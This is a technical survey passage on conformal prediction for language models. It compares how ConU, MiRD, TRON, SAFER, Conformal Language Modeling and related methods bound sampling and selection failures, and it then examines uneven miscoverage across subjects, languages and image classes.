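$$U(y)=1-\tfrac12 F(y)-\tfrac12\cdot\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}S(y,y_g)\,F(y_g),$$

where F is the share of draws with the same meaning, G is the number of groups, and S measures how similar y is to an answer from group g. The score is zero when all the draws agree, and it rises for answers that are rare and unlike the common ones.

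Wang and colleagues calibrate only on questions with at least one correct draw. Each question's score is that of its correct draw most similar to the reference, and the threshold is the usual score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Their theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α if the new question also has a correct draw. It therefore bounds the selection failure rate s, not the overall miscoverage p + s(1−p), where p is the sampling failure rate. With the 17.8% sampling failure rate in the earlier TriviaQA example, a 10% target still leads to about 26% overall miscoverage.

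The experiments used seven models and four datasets, with α = 0.1. Coverage ranged from 90.2% to 100%. The 100% was for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions on which the model's most likely answer was right 38% of the time. Ten draws are unlikely to have always included a correct answer to such questions, so the reported coverage probably leaves out the sampling failures. The average set size ranged from 1.03 answers (LLaMA-3-70B on TriviaQA) to 4.28 (LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on MedQA).

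Some sets were empty because every draw scored above the threshold. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, almost all the non-empty sets contained a correct answer, so most selection failures produced an empty set, which the user could see. But a sampling failure can produce a set of wrong answers that the user cannot distinguish from a set containing a correct one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot check whether a correct answer was among the draws.

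### MiRD: one bound for each kind of failure

MiRD, the method of Hu and colleagues, keeps the failed calibration questions and bounds the two failures separately. Let m be the number of the n calibration questions that have no correct answer within the budget. The first bound is

$$p \le E\!\left[\frac{m+1}{n+1}\right].$$

Because the questions are exchangeable, all n+1 of them, including the new one, have the same chance p of a sampling failure, so p is also the expected share of failures among them. The proof counts the new question as a failure, which cannot lower that share.

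The right-hand side has a simple value. On average m is np, so

$$E\!\left[\frac{m+1}{n+1}\right]=\frac{np+1}{n+1}=p+\frac{1-p}{n+1}.$$

The bound is p plus a margin of at most 1/(n+1). With 4,000 calibration questions, as in the TriviaQA experiments, the margin is about 0.02 percentage points. Hu and colleagues report gaps of 0.01 to 0.06 points between the measured failure rate and the bound for two LLaMA-3.1 models, averaged over 500 random splits. The average failure rate can exceed the bound only through noise, so the experiments were not a demanding test of the bound.

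Hu and colleagues also found their bound much tighter than the Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding bounds for every model. It is tighter because, like any average bound, it gives a weaker guarantee. With m = 178 failures in n = 1,000 questions, (m+1)/(n+1) is 17.9%, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at 95% confidence is 19.9%. 17.9% is a good estimate of the true failure rate p, but a figure computed this way is below p for nearly half of all calibration sets.

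#### The threshold and its extra assumption

The second stage uses the reference answer's score for every calibration question, whether or not the model drew a correct answer. The threshold is again the score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α₂)⌉, where α₂ is the limit on selection failure. If the model draws a correct answer to a new question, the relevant score is the lowest among its correct draws.

The proof assumes that, if sampling succeeds on the new question, that question's score is exchangeable with all n calibration scores. Exchangeable questions do not guarantee this, and it is false for the score Hu and colleagues use whenever sampling can fail. They score a question as one minus the share of draws that have the same meaning as the correct answer. A calibration question therefore scores 1 if sampling fails, while a new question with a correct answer among five draws scores at most 0.8.

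The assumption fails, but the bound on selection failure still holds, and an appendix to the paper gives an argument that avoids the assumption. A threshold computed only from the successful questions keeps selection failure within α₂ by the ordinary rank argument. Adding the failed questions, all with the highest possible score, increases the rank and puts no new score below the old ones, so the threshold cannot fall. A higher threshold keeps every answer that the lower one kept, so selection failure stays within α₂.

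This argument holds only if failed questions have the highest score and successful ones keep their earlier score. A score based on token probabilities could violate the first condition, since a model may give a fairly high probability to a reference answer that it happened not to draw. Adding that question could lower the threshold, and the guarantee would then depend on the extra assumption.

Combining the stages gives an overall bound of p + α₂(1−p), where the expected value of (m+1)/(n+1) replaces the unknown p. Hu and colleagues also give a simpler, looser bound that adds the two limits.

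#### Results on eight models

The eight models came from the LLaMA, Qwen, Vicuna and OpenChat families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. On TriviaQA with five draws, average selection failure was below α₂ and average overall miscoverage was below the bound for all eight. Overall miscoverage also stayed within the bound for the six models tested on the conversational question set CoQA.

MiRD had lower selection failure than ConU at the same α₂, as expected from the rising threshold. It also adapted its set sizes better to difficulty. Hu and colleagues called a question hard if the model's top answer was wrong. With LLaMA-3.1-8B on CoQA, MiRD returned larger sets for hard questions than for easy ones at strict targets, whereas ConU's difference was much smaller or reversed at most targets. A strict threshold can cause this reversal. If the threshold keeps only answers with a share of at least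 40%, a question whose five sampled answers all differ gets an empty set, while a question whose five answers are identical gets a set of one.

The comparison does not show that keeping the failed questions is better in itself, because when they all have the highest score, keeping them has the same effect as running ConU with a smaller α. A fair test would compare set sizes at equal overall miscoverage.

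### One threshold for both failures

A simpler method gives a stronger overall guarantee from the same data. It assigns every failed calibration question an infinite score, as Wang, Kuang and colleagues do, and every other question the lowest score among its correct draws. The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of all n scores, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. If the threshold is finite, the system keeps the draws that score no higher. If it is infinite, the target cannot be met with this budget, and the system should report that instead of returning sets as though they met it.

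Sampling failures now count toward the target. The table compares the two calibration methods, assuming 1,000 questions, a target of 0.1 and no ties between scores. Its two columns correspond to LLaMA-3.1-8B with five draws, one under a lenient correctness rule and the other under a strict one.

| | 49 sampling failures | 178 sampling failures |
|---|---|---|
| Misses if calibration discards the failed questions | 143 | 259 |
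| Misses if they stay in with an infinite score | 99 | 178 (target out of reach) |
| MiRD's estimated overall bound for α₂ = 0.1 | 14.5% | 26.1% |

In the first column, discarding the 49 failed questions leaves 951. The threshold removes every correct answer on 94 of these, for a total of 143 misses including the 49 failures. The single threshold removes every correct answer on only 50 questions, for a total of 99 misses. In the second column, even keeping every draw leaves 178 misses.

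MiRD's threshold equals this one whenever the latter is finite, because a score of 1 ranks the failed questions highest, as an infinite score does. With plenty of calibration data, MiRD's overall miscoverage in the first column is therefore at most about 10%, well below the 14.5% that its two-stage bound allows.

The single threshold needs no assumption beyond exchangeability. By the rank argument, the probability that the threshold is finite and the set omits the correct answer is at most α. For a high-confidence guarantee with δ = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson bound allows 84 misses in total, which leaves 35 for selection in the first column. A separate count of the calibration questions where sampling failed is still useful for deciding whether to draw more answers or find a better score.

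### TRON: the budget as a conformal threshold

A developer who can choose the budget can calibrate it like a threshold. *Sample then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRON, which needs only sampled answers and two limits, α₁ for sampling failure and α₂ for selection failure. For each calibration question, TRON counts the draws needed to get the first correct answer. The budget is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α₁)⌉-th smallest of the n counts.

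Suppose that of 19 calibration questions, eleven need one draw, three need two, and the other five need 3, 4, 6, 9 and 30. For α₁ = 0.1 the rank is 18, and the 18th smallest count is nine, so the system draws nine answers to every new question. The rank argument applies to counts as well as scores, so the probability that a new question needs more than nine draws is at most 10%.

Wang, Geng and colleagues require every calibration question to yield a correct answer eventually. The first step doesn't need this requirement if we count a question that never yields one as needing infinitely many draws. If one such question replaced the 30, the budget would stay at nine. With two such questions, the budget would be infinite, which is correct because the target could not be met.

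The second step scores each calibration question as one minus the share of draws that agree with the correct answer and sets a threshold for α₂. The stated limit on overall miscoverage is α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂, or 19% if α₁ and α₂ are both 10%. For the shares to be comparable, the calibration questions need the same number of draws as the new one. Scores computed at the chosen budget are also not strictly exchangeable, because the budget depends on the calibration questions but not on the new one. Choosing the budget on one half of the calibration questions and the threshold on the other half avoids this.

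The experiments covered eight models that answer questions about videos, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini, on two multiple-choice and two open-ended datasets. Average miscoverage stayed within the limits. Average set sizes ranged from 1.08 to 2.81 answers, and the closed models had the smallest sets on most datasets. For open-ended questions, merging answers with the same meaning made the set size a steadier measure of uncertainty as the target changed.

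### SAFER: a budget with a confidence bound

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) replaces the rank rule for the budget with a Clopper–Pearson bound. The user sets a maximum number of draws, the two limits and δ. For each budget up to the maximum, the method counts the calibration questions without a correct draw and computes an upper bound on the failure rate. It picks the smallest budget whose bound is at most α₁. If no budget qualifies, the method abstains from the whole task at that target.

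As with thresholds, trying many budgets does not weaken this guarantee, because an extra draw can never increase the number of failures.

Figures from Hu and colleagues illustrate how many more draws the extra confidence can require. With a similarity cutoff of 0.7, LLaMA-3.1-8B had no correct answer to 10.1% of TriviaQA questions after 10 draws, 8.6% after 15 and 7.6% after 20. Suppose 1,000 calibration questions match these rates and α₁ = 0.1. TRON allows 99 failures, so its budget is between 11 and 15 draws. SAFER with δ = 0.05 allows 84, so its budget is between 16 and 20. Under the stricter entailment rule, 10.7% of questions still have no correct answer after 20 draws, so neither method would find a budget within that maximum.

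SAFER then discards the calibration questions that failed at the chosen budget and uses conformal risk control on the rest to set a score threshold. The score is the negative log-probability of the whole answer, so SAFER needs token probabilities. Its stated guarantee is that overall miscoverage is at most α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂ with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set.

The two stages do not support this statement. Conformal risk control keeps the selection failure rate within α₂ only on average over calibration sets, so the threshold chosen from a particular calibration set can have a rate above α₂, and this can happen far more often than δ allows. The reported results are consistent with this. On TriviaQA with both limits at 5%, the overall limit is 9.75%. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 8.4% miscoverage with a spread of 1.4 points, and OpenChat-3.5 averaged 8.9% with a spread of 1.3. If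 these spreads are standard deviations across splits and the results are roughly normal, about one split in six exceeded the limit for the first model and one in four for the second. A guarantee with δ = 0.05 allows at most one in twenty. Some of the spread is noise from the finite test sets, so true violations are probably rarer than these estimates.

Average miscoverage was below the limit for all five models tested. With α₂ raised to 40%, the limit was 43% and the averages were between 41.0% and 42.3%. The guarantee would hold if both stages used a high-confidence bound, with δ divided between them and separate calibration questions for each.

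### Conformal Language Modeling: stopping when the set looks good enough

TRON and SAFER draw the same number of answers for easy and hard questions. The method of Quach and colleagues draws answers one at a time and can stop early. It uses three functions and a threshold for each:

1. Draw an answer and estimate its quality, for example by its probability under the model, adjusted for length. Reject the answer if its quality is below λ₂.
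2. Measure how much its wording overlaps with the answers already in the set. Reject it if the overlap with any of them exceeds λ₁.
3. Otherwise add it, and compute a confidence score for the set as a whole. Stop if this score is at least λ₃ or if the number of draws has reached a maximum, which is 20 in the experiments.

Quach and colleagues tried several confidence scores for the set: the number of draws so far, the quality of the best answer, and the sum of the qualities. For the question about the man behind The Chipmunks, the system might use the sum, with λ₂ = 0.3 and λ₃ = 1. The first draw, "Walt Disney", has a quality of 0.4 and enters the set. The second, "Chuck Jones", has a quality of 0.2, which is below λ₂, so the system rejects it. The third, "Ross Bagdasarian", has a quality of 0.7 and brings the sum to 1.1. This exceeds λ₃, so the system stops and returns "Walt Disney" and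 the correct answer, "Ross Bagdasarian".

If every draw were correct independently with a known probability q, the system could skip calibration and draw ⌈ln α / ln(1−q)⌉ answers, which is 11 for q = 0.2 and α = 0.1. In practice q is unknown and differs between questions, so the thresholds have to come from calibration data.

The method uses Learn then Test to check combinations of the three thresholds, in an order learned from a separate part of the data. Among the combinations that pass, it chooses the one that best balances keeping sets small with making few draws after the first acceptable answer.

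The method bounds overall miscoverage with high confidence. A set without an acceptable answer counts as a miss whether the model never produced one or a threshold rejected it, so the method need not assume that sampling finds an acceptable answer. The questions must be sampled independently from one distribution. If no combination passes, the method abstains, which is more likely when the maximum number of draws is lower.

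The tests covered chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA questions, with δ = 0.05. Average miscoverage over 100 trials never exceeded the target, though a direct test of the guarantee would report the share of individual trials that exceeded it. For TriviaQA with LLaMA-13B, both quality-based scores produced sets less than half the size of those from counting draws, averaged over the targets. For the longer texts, counting gave sets of competitive size but wasted more draws. Stopping based on the quality of the best answer generally wasted the fewest draws.

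Quach and colleagues calibrate a second threshold to mark individual sentences as likely to be correct. Its guarantee limits the chance of marking any incorrect sentence, which is a different error from miscoverage. Both guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For an X-ray, a doctor could then see several candidate reports with the more reliable findings highlighted.

### Missing mass: an explicit label for everything else

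All the methods so far fail or abstain when the target is below the sampling failure rate. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues) makes every target reachable by adding a label, "everything else", that stands for all the answers the model has not drawn. A set with this label always counts as covering the correct answer. The aim is to use the label as rarely as possible for a given average number of draws.

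Their method relies on the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next draw will be a new answer. The estimate is N₁/t, where t is the number of draws so far and N₁ is the number of different answers seen exactly once. Noorani and colleagues add an estimate of how much one more draw would reduce it:

$$\text{expected reduction} \approx \frac{2N_2}{t^2},$$

where N₂ is the number of different answers seen exactly twice. To see where this comes from, suppose an answer has probability q. One more draw reduces the missing mass by the sum of q²(1−q)ᵗ over all answers. The expected number of answers seen exactly twice in t+2 draws is the same sum multiplied by (t+2)(t+1)/2. Dividing by that factor, and using the N₂ already observed, gives the estimate for large t.

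The ten answers to the Chipmunks question were "Ross Bagdasarian" four times, "Walt Disney" three times, "David Seville" twice and "Chuck Jones" once. One answer appears once and one appears twice, so the estimated missing mass is 1/10, and another draw is expected to reduce it by 2/100, or two percentage points. If the system groups Bagdasarian with Seville, the counts become 6, 3 and 1. The estimated missing mass is still 1/10, but no answer appears exactly twice, so the expected reduction is zero. The grouping can therefore determine whether another draw looks worthwhile.

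#### The stopping rule and the label

Under the theory, a system should keep drawing while the expected reduction is large and stop when it falls below a cutoff, which is chosen using a separate part of the calibration data to match the budget. The printed algorithm instead stops when the estimated reduction is large. Correcting this by reversing the condition would also require a minimum number of draws. After one draw, no answer can have appeared twice, so the estimate is zero and the system would stop immediately. The coverage guarantee holds under either condition, provided that the same rule applies to the calibration questions and the new one.

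Each drawn answer gets a score of one minus its estimated probability. The special label "everything else" gets two minus the missing mass, which is 1.9 in the example, so drawn answers always rank ahead of it. Each calibration question contributes the score of its correct answer if the model drew that answer, and the score of "everything else" if not. The threshold follows from the usual rank rule.

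With 178 sampling failures in 1,000 calibration questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the score of rank 901. The 822 successful questions have the lowest scores, so this is the 79th lowest score among the failed ones. New sets then contain every drawn answer, plus the label wherever the estimated missing mass is high enough. At least 79 of the calibration questions need the label, and the actual number is larger because some successful questions also have a high missing mass. Across the population, the share of sets with the label must be at least p − α.

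How close a system can get to that minimum depends on how well the missing mass predicts sampling failure. The theory assumes the model's answers follow the true distribution of correct answers, but a real model can repeat the same wrong answers, as in the museum example. In Azizi's tests, the Good–Turing estimate detected failures only slightly better than chance.

#### How often the label appears

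Noorani and colleagues compared their method with Conformal Language Modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, at the same average number of draws. They had to add the special label to both, since neither was designed for it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 95% target, the label appeared in 16% of their method's sets, compared with 70% for Conformal Language Modeling and 61% for SCOPE-Gen. On questions about geometric shapes, with a 60% target, the figures were 7%, 40% and 38%, respectively.

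The advantage shrinks when the target is far beyond what the model can do. For the shapes with a 90% target, the label appeared in 76% of their sets, compared with 77% for Conformal Language Modeling. On GSM8K, the share of sets containing the label rose from zero at a 90% target to 16% at 95% and 48% at 97%. These datasets had only 250 to 300 questions, half of them used for calibration, so the exact figures are uncertain.

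The method also worked with GPT-4o on SimpleQA's difficult questions. At a 60% coverage target, the label appeared in 4% of its sets, compared with 16% for a simple fixed-budget baseline, but its sets named 3.5 answers on average, compared with the baseline's 0.9. At an 80% target, the shares of sets with the label were 40% and 48%. As with Azizi's warnings, the coverage figure means little without the share of sets that carry the label.

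### Posterior sampling: a guarantee for a single response

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, also calibrate which samples to keep, but they return one response instead of a set. Their guarantee bounds the expected loss of that response, for example the chance that it contains a false claim. It does not bound miscoverage, although the method has a similar name to that of Quach and colleagues.

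For each question, the system draws several responses (20 in the experiments). Another model gives each claim a confidence rating, given the claims before it, and the product of these ratings is the response's score. The system keeps the responses that score at least τ and picks one of them at random. So that a safe option always exists, it also includes an abstention with a small fixed weight w, set to 0.1.

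Suppose 10 of the 20 responses pass the threshold and 2 of these contain a false claim. The 10 responses have a combined weight of 0.9 × 10/20 = 0.45, and abstaining has a weight of 0.1. The system abstains with probability 0.1/0.55, or 18%, and returns a false claim with probability 0.09/0.55, or 16%. If only one response passes, it abstains with probability 69%, and if none passes, it always abstains.

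A stricter τ can increase this risk by removing a correct response and leaving a false one. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore replace the risk at each τ with the largest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. They then choose τ by conformal risk control. If the questions are exchangeable and the final response comes from the same number of draws as in calibration, the expected loss is at most α. For a sampler that works with the model's full distribution, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many draws per question.

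In tests of Llama-3.3-70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, posterior sampling and a reimplementation of Mohri and Hashimoto's method, which deletes doubtful claims, both met their factuality targets. For mathematics, where each step depends on the ones before, deleting claims left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. Posterior sampling produced complete solutions more often at these targets.

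For biographies, the better method depends on how a user values a refusal. A model judge rated the biographies that posterior sampling returned as more complete and helpful than the edited ones at strict targets. When refusals counted too, it rated the edited biographies higher. The biographies that posterior sampling returned were also slightly less likely to be entirely true at strict targets, because refusals account for part of the guarantee.

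### Comparing the guarantees

For a single deployment with a fixed budget, one threshold with a Clopper–Pearson bound is the simplest method whose guarantee covers both kinds of failure and holds with high confidence. Conformal Language Modeling offers the same kind of guarantee and can also use fewer draws on easy questions, but it has more settings to calibrate. The table lists what each method bounds and what it requires besides exchangeable questions.

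| Method | What it calibrates | What the guarantee limits | Type of guarantee | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConU | Threshold | Selection failure, at most α | Average | A correct draw for the new question |
| MiRD | Threshold | Overall miscoverage, at most p + α₂(1−p) | Average | Highest score for failed questions, or exchangeable scores after successful sampling |
| One threshold, infinite scores | Threshold | A finite threshold together with a miss, at most α | Average, or high-confidence with a Clopper–Pearson bound | Independent questions for high confidence |
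| TRON | Budget and threshold | Overall miscoverage, at most α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂ | Average | An eventual correct draw for every calibration question; equal numbers of draws |
| SAFER | Budget and threshold | Overall miscoverage, at most α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂ | High-confidence for the budget, average for the threshold | Independent questions |
| Conformal Language Modeling | Quality, similarity and stopping thresholds | Overall miscoverage, at most α | High-confidence | Independent questions |
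| Missing mass | Stopping rule and threshold | Sets with neither the correct answer nor "everything else", at most α | Average | Separate data for the stopping rule |
| Posterior sampling | Threshold on whole responses | Expected loss of one response, at most α | Average | The same number of draws as in calibration |

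## How miscoverage differs between subgroups, and how to measure it

A bound on overall miscoverage limits how many misses there are but not where they fall. Suppose the inputs divide into groups that don't overlap, and group g has a share π_g of the inputs and miscoverage m_g. The overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by share:

$$P(\text{miss})=\sum_g \pi_g\,m_g.$$

Suppose 80% of inputs are easy and the prediction sets omit the correct answer for 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and the sets omit it for 30%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. The system meets a 10% target, but someone who asks only hard questions gets a set without the correct answer 30% of the time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall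 but for none of those under 25.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of inputs. If hard inputs rose from 20% to 50% of the total, overall miscoverage would rise to 17.5% even if neither group's rate changed.

### What the overall bound implies for one group

No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. If overall miscoverage is at most α, then π_g m_g ≤ α, and therefore

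$$m_g \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi_g}.$$

For α = 0.1, miscoverage is at most 20% in a group with half of the inputs and at most 50% in a group with a fifth of them. If a group has 10% of the inputs or less, the bound is 100% or more, so the system could omit the correct answer for every input in the group and still meet its overall target.

If the overall miscoverage rate is at most 10%, the rate in a subgroup that makes up 20% of the questions can be as high as 50%. The overall guarantee can't give a tighter bound, because a system whose answer sets omit the correct answer for half of that subgroup's questions, and for no others, has an overall rate of exactly 10%.

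By the same reasoning, groups with miscoverage of at least r together contain at most a fraction α/r of all inputs. At α = 0.1, groups whose answer sets omit the correct answer at least half the time make up at most 20% of inputs, but the bound doesn't identify which groups these are.

Each group's bound follows from the overall bound by arithmetic, so it provides the same type of guarantee. If the overall bound holds on average over calibration sets, so does each group's bound. If the overall bound holds for the chosen threshold with 95% confidence, the bounds for all groups hold simultaneously with the same confidence.

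Lowering the overall miscoverage target could protect small groups, but it would make the answer sets large. Barber and colleagues point out that keeping miscoverage at or below 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of the data would require an overall target of 0.5%.

### Why one threshold produces gaps

A group's coverage, F_g(q̂), is the fraction of its correct answers that score at or below the pooled threshold q̂. This threshold makes the groups' fractions average about 1 − α, but they are equal only if the groups' score distributions agree at q̂.

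In the example with easy and hard inputs, suppose the threshold is 0.78, and 95% of the correct answers to easy inputs score at or below it, but only 70% of the correct answers to hard inputs do. To cover 90% of the hard inputs, the threshold might have to be 0.93. More calibration data would not remove this difference in coverage, because it only makes the estimate of the pooled threshold more precise.

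*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this relation and tests it on forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers rather than on language models. Among larger groups of patients, coverage tended to be lower where the group's own threshold was higher relative to the pooled one, with a correlation of −0.83. Coverage averaged 6.1 percentage points below target for patients with high genetic risk or severe disease. It was on target on average for the demographic groups, but about 5 points too low for patients aged 80 or over.

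Indirect evidence suggests that language models' score distributions differ by subject. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) set a threshold on one MMLU subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The thresholds would transfer if the distributions were alike, but every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and for several models even the median pair was below it.

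### Which groups can be recognised in use

A group's miscoverage rate is useful only if the user can tell which group an input belongs to. The table lists the main ways of forming groups.

| Basis for the groups | Example | Known when the system returns a set? |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the input | Subject, language, length | Yes, though a classifier may have to infer them |
| Visible behaviour of the model | Set size, agreement between sampled answers | Yes |
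| Success of the model | Whether any sampled answer is correct | No |
| The true answer | All requests that are really about setting an alarm | No |
| The exact input | This question, word for word | Yes, but usually no other question shares it |

Subgroups are usually defined by features. Some features have to be inferred, which adds errors. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used a language model to sort 1,810 clinical questions into six types, such as diagnosis and treatment. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 94 of 100 questions.

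Coverage can differ sharply between questions where the model sampled a correct answer and questions where it didn't, but these groups can only be identified once the correct answers are known. Testoni and Calixto sampled 20 responses per question from Llama-3.1-70B, and at least one was correct for 95.4% of questions. The prediction sets covered the correct answer for 85.5% of all questions, which means they covered it for 89.6% of the questions with a correct sample and 0% of the rest.

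Some groupings by the true answer are circular. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) grouped cases by the probability the model gave to the true next token. Coverage was 91.3% where that probability was above 0.5 and 88.1% where it was at most 0.1, and the paper concludes that the method doesn't fail systematically for particular kinds of input. But nobody can assign a new case to one of these groups without knowing the answer. If the score were one minus the probability, the grouping would also determine coverage, because the set would contain every true answer with a probability above the cut-off and none with a probability below it.

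Coverage can differ between groups defined by the true answer even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the answer set omits one option, which has a 5% chance of being correct. Across questions that look like this one, the set omits the correct answer 5% of the time, but it does so every time the unlikely option is correct. Low coverage for one true answer therefore doesn't show that coverage is poor for any recognisable kind of input.

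Conditioning on the exact input would be the strongest guarantee, but no useful method can provide it for every distribution.

### How precisely a group's rate can be measured

If a group has n independent test items and a true miscoverage of m, the standard error of its measured miscoverage is √(m(1−m)/n). For m = 0.1, this error is 4.2 percentage points with 50 items and 1.3 points with 500.

Suppose the answer sets miss exactly 10% of the test items. With 5 misses in 50, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true miss rate runs from about 3% to 22%. With 50 misses in 500, it runs from about 7.5% to 13%. A group with a true miss rate of 15% has a 22% chance of showing 5 or fewer misses in 50 items, and so appearing to meet a 10% target. With 500 items, the chance of appearing to meet that target is only about 0.1%.

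Many benchmarks have too few questions per subject to measure each subject's miscoverage precisely. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) used 56 MMLU subjects, which have between 91 and 1,534 questions each, with a median of 173. If half of the median subject's questions go to calibration, the miscoverage rate measured on the other half has a standard error of about 3.2 points.

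#### The worst of many groups

Reports often single out the group with the lowest measured coverage, but the lowest of many noisy measurements is usually below that group's true coverage. Suppose 20 groups all have a true coverage of 90%. With 50 test items each, the lowest measured coverage will be around 82%, and there is a 39% chance that at least one group's measured coverage is 80% or less. With 500 items each, the lowest will be around 87.5%.

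There are several ways to correct for this. One is to pick the worst group on half of the test data and measure its coverage on the other half. Another is to widen the groups' confidence intervals enough that they all hold simultaneously, for example with a Bonferroni correction. A third is to simulate a system with 90% coverage in every group, using the real group sizes, and see how low the worst group's measured coverage tends to be.

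#### What hundreds of random splits can test

Many studies randomly split a benchmark into calibration and test halves, repeat this 100 or more times, and average the coverage. This average should match the target for any dataset, because a random split makes the two halves exchangeable. It therefore mainly checks that the code applies the threshold rule correctly. It doesn't show whether future questions will resemble the benchmark or whether coverage differs between subgroups.

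For the same reason, some reassuring results by subject don't show that a pooled threshold would cover all subjects equally. Kumar and colleagues set a separate threshold for each subject, using random splits of its questions. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) likewise made 100 random splits within each of eight subjects, and average miscoverage was below the target in every subject.

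More splits don't add questions either. In 200 half-and-half splits, each question is in the test half about 100 times, so dividing the spread of the results by √200 would greatly understate the uncertainty about new questions. Mariya makes this point about the medical exam study, where coverage for Qwen2.5-7B in English averaged 90.5% over 100 splits. When Mariya also resampled the questions, the 95% range for a single split was 86.0% to 93.5%.

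Averaging over splits is more informative when several groups share one pooled threshold, because the split doesn't force each group's coverage to the target. The precision still depends on the number of distinct questions in the group, so for a subject with 74 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points however many splits there are.

### Coverage by subject and language

The table shows the lowest group coverage in three studies that used one pooled threshold with a 90% target. The last column gives the number of standard errors between that coverage and the overall coverage, assuming the group's true coverage equals the overall coverage.

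| Study and model | Groups | Overall coverage | Lowest group | Items in that group | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mariya, Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | Medical subjects | 90.1% | 78.3% (surgery) | 128 | 4.5 |
| Mariya, Qwen2.5-7B, English | Medical subjects | 90.5% | 81.2% (microbiology) | 74 | 2.7 |
| Yao and colleagues, gpt-6-luna | 51 languages | 91% | 84% (Khmer) | 150 | 3.0 |
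| Testoni and Calixto, DeepSeek-R1-70B | Six specialties | 93.8% | 91.0% (gastroenterology) | 145 | 1.4 |
| Testoni and Calixto, Llama-3.1-70B | Six specialties | 85.5% | 83.3% (infectious diseases) | about 145 | 0.8 |

The Arabic surgery result is the clearest sign of a real gap. If true coverage were 90% in all 19 specialties in that benchmark, a given group of 128 questions would show a shortfall this large less than 0.01% of the time, and at least one of the 19 specialties would show one about 0.1% of the time. The English microbiology result is weaker evidence, because if 20 subjects of that size all had 90% true coverage, at least one would do this badly about a quarter of the time. Mariya calls the figures for individual subjects exploratory.

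The differences between specialties in Testoni and Calixto's results are about as large as chance would produce. The lowest of six equal groups should be about 1.3 standard errors below the average, and the two models' lowest groups were 0.8 and 1.4 below. Llama-3.1-70B's 80% coverage on "definition" questions is even weaker evidence of a difference, because the published percentages are consistent with a group of only 15 questions. The overall coverage of 85.5% is harder to explain by chance because it is almost four standard errors below the target. The calibration questions may have been easier for the model than the test questions.

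#### Fifty-one languages

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-6-luna, a recent OpenAI model that returns a probability for each option in a fixed list. The model had to identify which of 59 intents a user's request to a voice assistant expressed. The test used the same 150 requests in each of 51 languages. Coverage was 93% in English, 87% in Swahili, 86% in Javanese and 84% in Khmer.

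They also report coverage below 90% in 16 of the 51 languages. This count is weak evidence by itself, because if every language had a true coverage of 91%, around 15 would still measure below 90% with 150 independent requests per language. Khmer's figure isn't conclusive either, since it is the lowest of 51.

The languages with low coverage were ones where the model was less accurate, which is more telling. It chose the right intent for 83% of the English requests but only 68% of those in Swahili and 64% of those in Javanese. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) found the same pattern with another classifier, where a pooled threshold gave well-resourced languages more coverage than the target and difficult languages less. Together, the two studies make a real language gap likely, though its size for any one language is uncertain.

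Changing the score to a randomised version of APS didn't remove the gap. Yao and colleagues found coverage below 90% in 24 languages, with a low of 85%.

#### Related errors in generated text

Studies of generated text report similar gaps for other kinds of error. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated the factuality of long answers and found that one global threshold met the overall target but missed it within individual categories. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) reports nearly perfect overall coverage on biographies but coverage errors within subgroups. These guarantees concern false claims in a text, so the gap sizes don't apply to prediction sets.

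The same problem arises for systems that either give one answer or decline to answer. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the permitted level in up to 47% of trials after the mix of groups changed.

### Gaps between classes in image-text models

The largest measured gaps come from models that match images to written labels. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested three families of these models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP). They calibrated on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and tested on drawings of the same kinds, with a 90% target and the APS score.

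Overall coverage on the drawings was about 86% for all three families, but between 10% and 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst classes had 0% coverage. Chance can't explain this spread. If every class had 90% coverage, then with 50 drawings per class the expected number of classes below 70% would be about 0.02 out of 1,000, but Sharma and Dutta found at least 100.

Coverage was low mainly where the model was often wrong. The set contained the true label 97% to 99% of the time when the model's top label was correct, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. Overall coverage can still look acceptable because it averages the two groups. For example, CLIP was right on 48% of the drawings, so coverage of 98% on those and about 75% on the rest would give the overall 86%.

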